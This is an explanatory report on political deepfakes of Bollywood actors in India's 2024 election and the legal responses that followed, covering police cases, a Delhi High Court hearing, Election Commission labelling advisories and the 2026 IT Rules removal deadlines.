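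The closest test of political deepfakes is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the experiment followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. Some watched a fake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than real speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had liked them. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians'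 reputations, though most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

The fakes lowered viewers' opinion of the person who seemed to be speaking but did not change their wider political beliefs. In the Varanasi clip, that person was Singh, not Modi. If the result carries over to India, the most likely damage was to Singh's standing with fans who support Modi.

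## Police, the High Court and the Election Commission, 2024 to 2026

Mumbai police opened a case over the Khan video on 17 April, the day Paul posted the Singh clip. Eastern Eye's *Aamir Khan deepfake video* reports that officers at Khar police station registered an FIR against an unidentified person after Khan's office complained. They cited sections 419 and 420 of the Indian Penal Code, on impersonation and cheating, and provisions of the Information Technology Act.

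The Singh case followed on Tuesday 23 April. The cyber cell of the Maharashtra state police registered an FIR against the X account @sujataindia1st on a complaint from the actor's father, Jugjeet Singh Bhavnani. NDTV lists the offences as cheating (section 417), forgery for the purpose of cheating (468) and forgery to harm a reputation (469), again with provisions of the Information Technology Act.

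Khan's spokesperson mentioned an FIR on 16 April and Singh's did so on 22 April, in each case a day before the police registered one. They probably meant the complaint, since people often say they have "filed an FIR" when they have submitted a complaint.

The more important difference is that Khan's office did not say who was responsible, while Bhavnani alleged that the holder of the X account had made the deepfake. The public evidence does not show this. NDTV gives the account's handle, which fits Sujata Paul, but no name, and Reuters could not establish who made either video. Forgery in Indian law means making a false document or electronic record, not just sharing one, so to prove those two offences the police would have to trace the file back beyond the post.

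NDTV's report ends with the police saying they were still investigating, and Eastern Eye's ends with the registration. Neither report covers whether the police later charged or arrested anyone, or closed the cases. The claim that the account holder made the Singh video remains an allegation.

### "You'll have to live with it"

On 1 May, with two of the seven voting phases over, an organisation called Lawyers Voice asked the Delhi High Court to have the Election Commission write guidelines, either for verifying video messages or for banning deepfakes in campaign material until the results. It argued that platforms took 24 to 48 hours to respond to a fake, by which time the damage was done, The Tribune (2024) reported. According to *AI In Elections; Democracy’s Digital Ally Or A Threat?*, an article by the Indian law firm Naik Naik, the petitioner also wanted the Commission to collect data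 on deepfakes of political figures and report to the court, and Google, Meta and X to remove and block such videos. The petition cited the Khan and Singh videos among its examples.

Acting Chief Justice Manmohan and Justice Manmeet PS Arora heard the case on 2 May and declined to make policy during an election. NDTV (2024) quotes the bench as telling the petitioner, "You'll have to live with it." The judges said that people had always spread rumours about politicians and that only the method had changed. They also said that any such policy should be made before an election, and that the court should trust the Commission to act.

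Their point about timing was reasonable for a court hearing the case with five phases of voting left, but it is a weaker excuse for the Commission, because the digital-rights group SFLC.in and others had written to it about this danger in March, before voting began. The *Joint letter to ECI on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024) pointed out that Article 324 of the constitution gives the Commission full powers to direct and control elections.

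Jayant Mehta, the petitioner's lawyer, also proposed that the Commission approve political content on social media in advance, as it already did with advertisements for print and electronic media. The bench compared this to making politicians get permission before they speak at a rally, and noted that they often give impromptu speeches in the street. This is a good objection to approving everything a politician posts, but a weaker one for a produced video with a voice-over and a party symbol at the end, which looks much more like an advertisement than a street speech.

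The order quoted in The Walkers' *Delhi High Court Directs Election Commission to Address Deepfake Video Concerns* (2024) allowed the petitioner, Lawyers Voice, to submit a full set of demands to the Commission that day and directed the Commission to decide on them by 6 May. Naik Naik nevertheless calls the outcome a dismissal.

### Were the accounts disabled?

At the hearing, the Commission's lawyer said that the deepfakes cited in the petition, including those of Khan and Singh, were no longer online. According to NDTV, the lawyer added that complainants had gone to the police and that the accounts behind the posts "have been disabled".

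The second statement is right, since the police had registered both FIRs by then. The first is plausible for the best-known post, Paul's, which had disappeared by 21 April. It needs more support as a claim about every copy, because Reuters found copies of the two fakes still online after X and Facebook had told the Mumbai police that the Khan video was down.

The lawyer's statement about the accounts is the hardest to accept without confirmation from X or Facebook. Paul's post disappeared, but she could have deleted it and kept her account. Several Congress-linked accounts had posted the Khan fakes too, and disabling all of them would have been a drastic step in the middle of a campaign. In its report on the hearing, NDTV did not give any handles or dates, or say who had disabled the accounts. The lawyer may still have been right about some of them.

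The judges seem to have accepted it. They said the Commission should act against accounts that repeatedly post fakes and should publish their names. Naik Naik quotes the court's remark that no technology can stop people uploading deepfakes and that disabling an account is the most anyone can do.

### Three hours for the parties

The Commission issued its directions on 6 May, the last day the court had allowed. It ordered parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video. A party must remove such material within three hours of being told about it and must also warn the person responsible, according to the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024). Parties must report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. If a problem persists, they must take it to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals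 against platforms' decisions under India's 2021 IT Rules. These rules set out what online platforms must remove and how fast.

The press note refers only to "certain violations" by parties and their representatives, and does not mention either actor or the petition. Deccan Herald (2024) made the connection by recalling the Khan and Singh videos in its report on the directions. The press note also told parties not to use children in campaigns or depict harm to animals.

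If the directions had been in force in April, they would have covered Paul's post, which stayed up for at least three days. Fact-checkers had called the clip a fake by 18 April, and anyone who sent one of their articles to Congress would have given the party notice. But the press note sets no new penalty for a party that ignores the deadline. The only consequence it requires for the person who posted the fake is a warning from their party.

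The Election Commission also had a stronger tool, the removal order, which it had already used on X. On 19 April, Ashlesh Biradar asked it under India's right-to-information law how many of these orders it had sent the company. *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India* (Samariya, 2025) gives a total of 23 since January 2023, five of them concerning the 2024 general election. The Election Commission refused to release copies, citing the privacy of third parties. Samariya, the head of the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals under that law, upheld its reply. Without the copies, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the five orders concerned the Khan videos, which had been online since 12 April.

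X obeyed at least some of the orders under protest. On 16 April it announced that it had withheld several political posts in India until the end of the election. DW's *X blocks posts in India after election commission order* (2024) quotes the company's view that "freedom of expression should extend to these posts and political speech in general". According to the Commission, the posts included unverified claims about political opponents. These were ordinary attacks of a kind the Model Code restricts. X's objection is easier to defend for them than for a cloned voice, because removing words Ranveer Singh never said does not stop him from speaking.

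### From warnings to labels

In 2025 the Commission began to regulate AI material that parties use openly, as well as deceptive material. It issued its first advisory on labels on 16 January, before the state election in Delhi. Shemin Joy reported in Deccan Herald that the Commission asked parties to mark AI material "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Days before the advisory, police in Delhi had registered a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed the city, over AI videos of Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah.

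The Commission repeated the request that autumn for the election in the eastern state of Bihar. Its note *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (Election Commission of India, 2025), dated 9 October, extended the duty to party leaders, candidates and "star campaigners", the prominent speakers whom parties register for a campaign. The note required the label to be prominent but did not specify its size.

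A second advisory on 24 October filled that gap. The label must cover at least 10 percent of the visible area, at the top of the screen for video, or the first 10 percent of an audio recording. The party must also disclose who generated the material. The advisory, quoted in The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*, sets a three-hour limit for removing fakes found on "official party handles". Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* reports that parties must keep records of their AI material, including its creators and timestamps, for the Commission to inspect. According to Business Today (2025), the advisory applies to all elections until further orders.

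A label would not have made the Singh clip acceptable under this advisory, which also prohibits unlawful material that misrepresents a person's voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters. The record-keeping would have helped investigators in 2024, who had no file showing who made the clip. But a record only exists if the party commissioned the work or admits to it. Paul posted from an account in her own name, and it is at best unclear whether that counts as an official party handle.

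### The 2026 rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) put the main burden on the platforms. The government published them in the official gazette on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. They amend the IT Rules, which platforms must follow to keep their "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what users post.

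The amendment defines "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material created or altered by computer that shows a person or event in a way viewers could take for real. Routine edits made in good faith, such as noise reduction or compression, do not count if they leave the meaning unchanged. The law firm Freshfields notes that the definition includes voice cloning but not AI-written text.

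The amendment also cuts several deadlines. The first column shows what sets each one running.

| What the platform receives | Deadline in 2024 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised government officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about impersonation or sexual images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
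| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Most news reports led with the three-hour limit. News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), from the state broadcaster, says the limit runs from when the government flags the material or a court orders its removal, not from the upload. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers from the ministry, gives the example of a platform that receives a notice at 11 a.m. and must act by 2 p.m.

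### The Singh clip under today's rules

If someone made and posted the same video now, the first duty would fall on the company behind the voice-cloning tool. It must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making material that misrepresents a person's voice or statements in a way likely to deceive, and must warn them that they may face punishment. For permitted material, it must add a visible or audible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata identifying the tool. These measures don't help if the forger runs a freely available model on their own computer, where no company controls how it is used.

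Before publishing the video, X would have to ask the user whether it was synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the video if either indicated that it was. A user who took the man for a look-alike, as Paul said she had, could honestly answer no. Whether X labelled the video would then depend on a detector, and detectors are unreliable on Hindi speech from social media.

If X did recognise the clip, a label would probably not be enough. The labelling duty covers only synthetic material that the rules do not prohibit, and they prohibit deceptive portrayals of a person's voice or statements. X's 2024 response of labelling the post and leaving it up would therefore be hard to defend. A platform could argue that a prominent label stops the clip from being "likely to deceive" and so makes it permissible. The rules do not settle this. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, however,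 many people who had read a warning and agreed that a video was fake still relied on the video.

If the clip got through, someone would have to notify X. A fact-check or a journalist's question does not start either of the two short deadlines. The three-hour limit needs a court order or a notice from an officer authorised in writing, who must be at least a Deputy Inspector General if the notice comes from the police. Government agencies can send notices through a central portal, SAHYOG, according to IANS's *India Cracks Down on Deepfakes* (2026).

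For Singh, this limit might have made no difference. The police registered his father's complaint six days after Paul's post and two days after the post disappeared. A notice sent on the day of the FIR would have been too late under either deadline.

The two-hour limit for impersonation looks more useful because no officer has to be involved. Singh or someone acting for him could have complained directly to X. If his team had done so on 18 April, when fact-checks were already out, X would have had to act that day, two days before Reuters found the post still up.

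Large platforms must now use technology that finds exact duplicates of material they have removed after an order or official notice. Previously they only had to "endeavour" to use it. The new requirement could have caught some of the copies that Reuters found on X, but a trimmed or re-captioned version may not count as an exact duplicate. The duty also refers to material removed after an order or notice, so a removal that followed a private complaint might not trigger it.

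The amendment could also help identify whoever posted the fake. It requires platforms to tell users that the platform may disclose a violator's identity to the victim where the law allows. Disclosure would lead Singh's family to the account holder, who may not have made the video.

### The case against speed

Fast removal leaves little time to check whether a complaint is true. Under the present rules, Dinesh Lal Yadav, the BJP candidate who called his own genuine interview a deepfake, could complain of impersonation, and X would have two hours to decide whether to believe him. A cautious company would take the interview down, because it could lose its safe harbour if it wrongly left a fake online but would probably keep it if it wrongly removed a real interview. The amendment states that removals made in compliance with the rules do not affect a platform's protection.

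The amendment does not explicitly exempt satire, although its definition excludes clips that nobody would take for real. In 2025, a petitioner had asked the Supreme Court to require labels on all AI-generated content except satire and parody. In its order of 16 May, the court noted that the Delhi High Court was already considering the same issues in other cases (Supreme Court of India, 2025).

The government responds that the removal process has safeguards. According to Digital India, a government website, an earlier amendment, in force since November 2025, ensures that platforms remove unlawful content in a "transparent, proportionate and accountable manner". In August 2026 the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha that users could challenge platforms' decisions before a central appeals body. The ministry also made some concessions when it drafted the 2026 rules. ThePrint reports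 that the consultation version covered practically anything generated or altered by computer, while the final text focuses more on content likely to deceive.

These safeguards work better for official notices than for private complaints. The senior-officer requirement restrains the police but doesn't stop a candidate from lying to X. An appeal can restore a post, but during a campaign that may not happen until after the vote. When Biradar asked the Commission whether it heard people before ordering their posts removed, and whether they could appeal, it replied that no such information was available. The Singh clip still didn't merit protection, since the original was public and X could have compared the two in minutes. Recordings with no earlier version to check against are harder to judge.

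### The 2026 elections and the warnings about 2027

The new rules had their first large electoral test in the spring of 2026, when four states and the territory of Puducherry voted. The Commission said it had acted on more than 11,000 posts and links since 15 March. The Tribune's *Action taken against 11K posts over ‘unlawful’ claims* reports that this included removals, FIRs, clarifications and rebuttals. The total covers every kind of unlawful post, from breaches of the Model Code to false stories about voting procedures, so it doesn't show how many were deepfakes. It also can't be compared with the 23 orders of 2023 and 2024, which went only to X. The Commission told platforms it expected them to act on misleading AI content within three hours of notice, but the total doesn't show how often they met that limit.

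Seven more states are due to vote in 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, where Singh gave his interview. In October 2026, unnamed intelligence officials told the reporter Vicky Nanjappa that hostile groups might increase their output from five or ten political deepfakes a day to between 100 and 150. Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, reports that the officials think the groups would aim to overwhelm fact-checkers, and that the danger is greatest in rural areas, where people share videos on WhatsApp.

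The officials offered no evidence for the numbers, and such forecasts deserve some caution. Nanjappa's article also states, without naming a source, that 75 percent of voters were exposed to synthetic media in 2024. That figure could include openly labelled campaign videos, so it is little help in judging how many voters were deceived. The concern about volume is still fair, because both of the new short deadlines begin only after someone finds a fake and reports it to the platform, and the person whose voice it imitates may never hear it if it circulates on WhatsApp.
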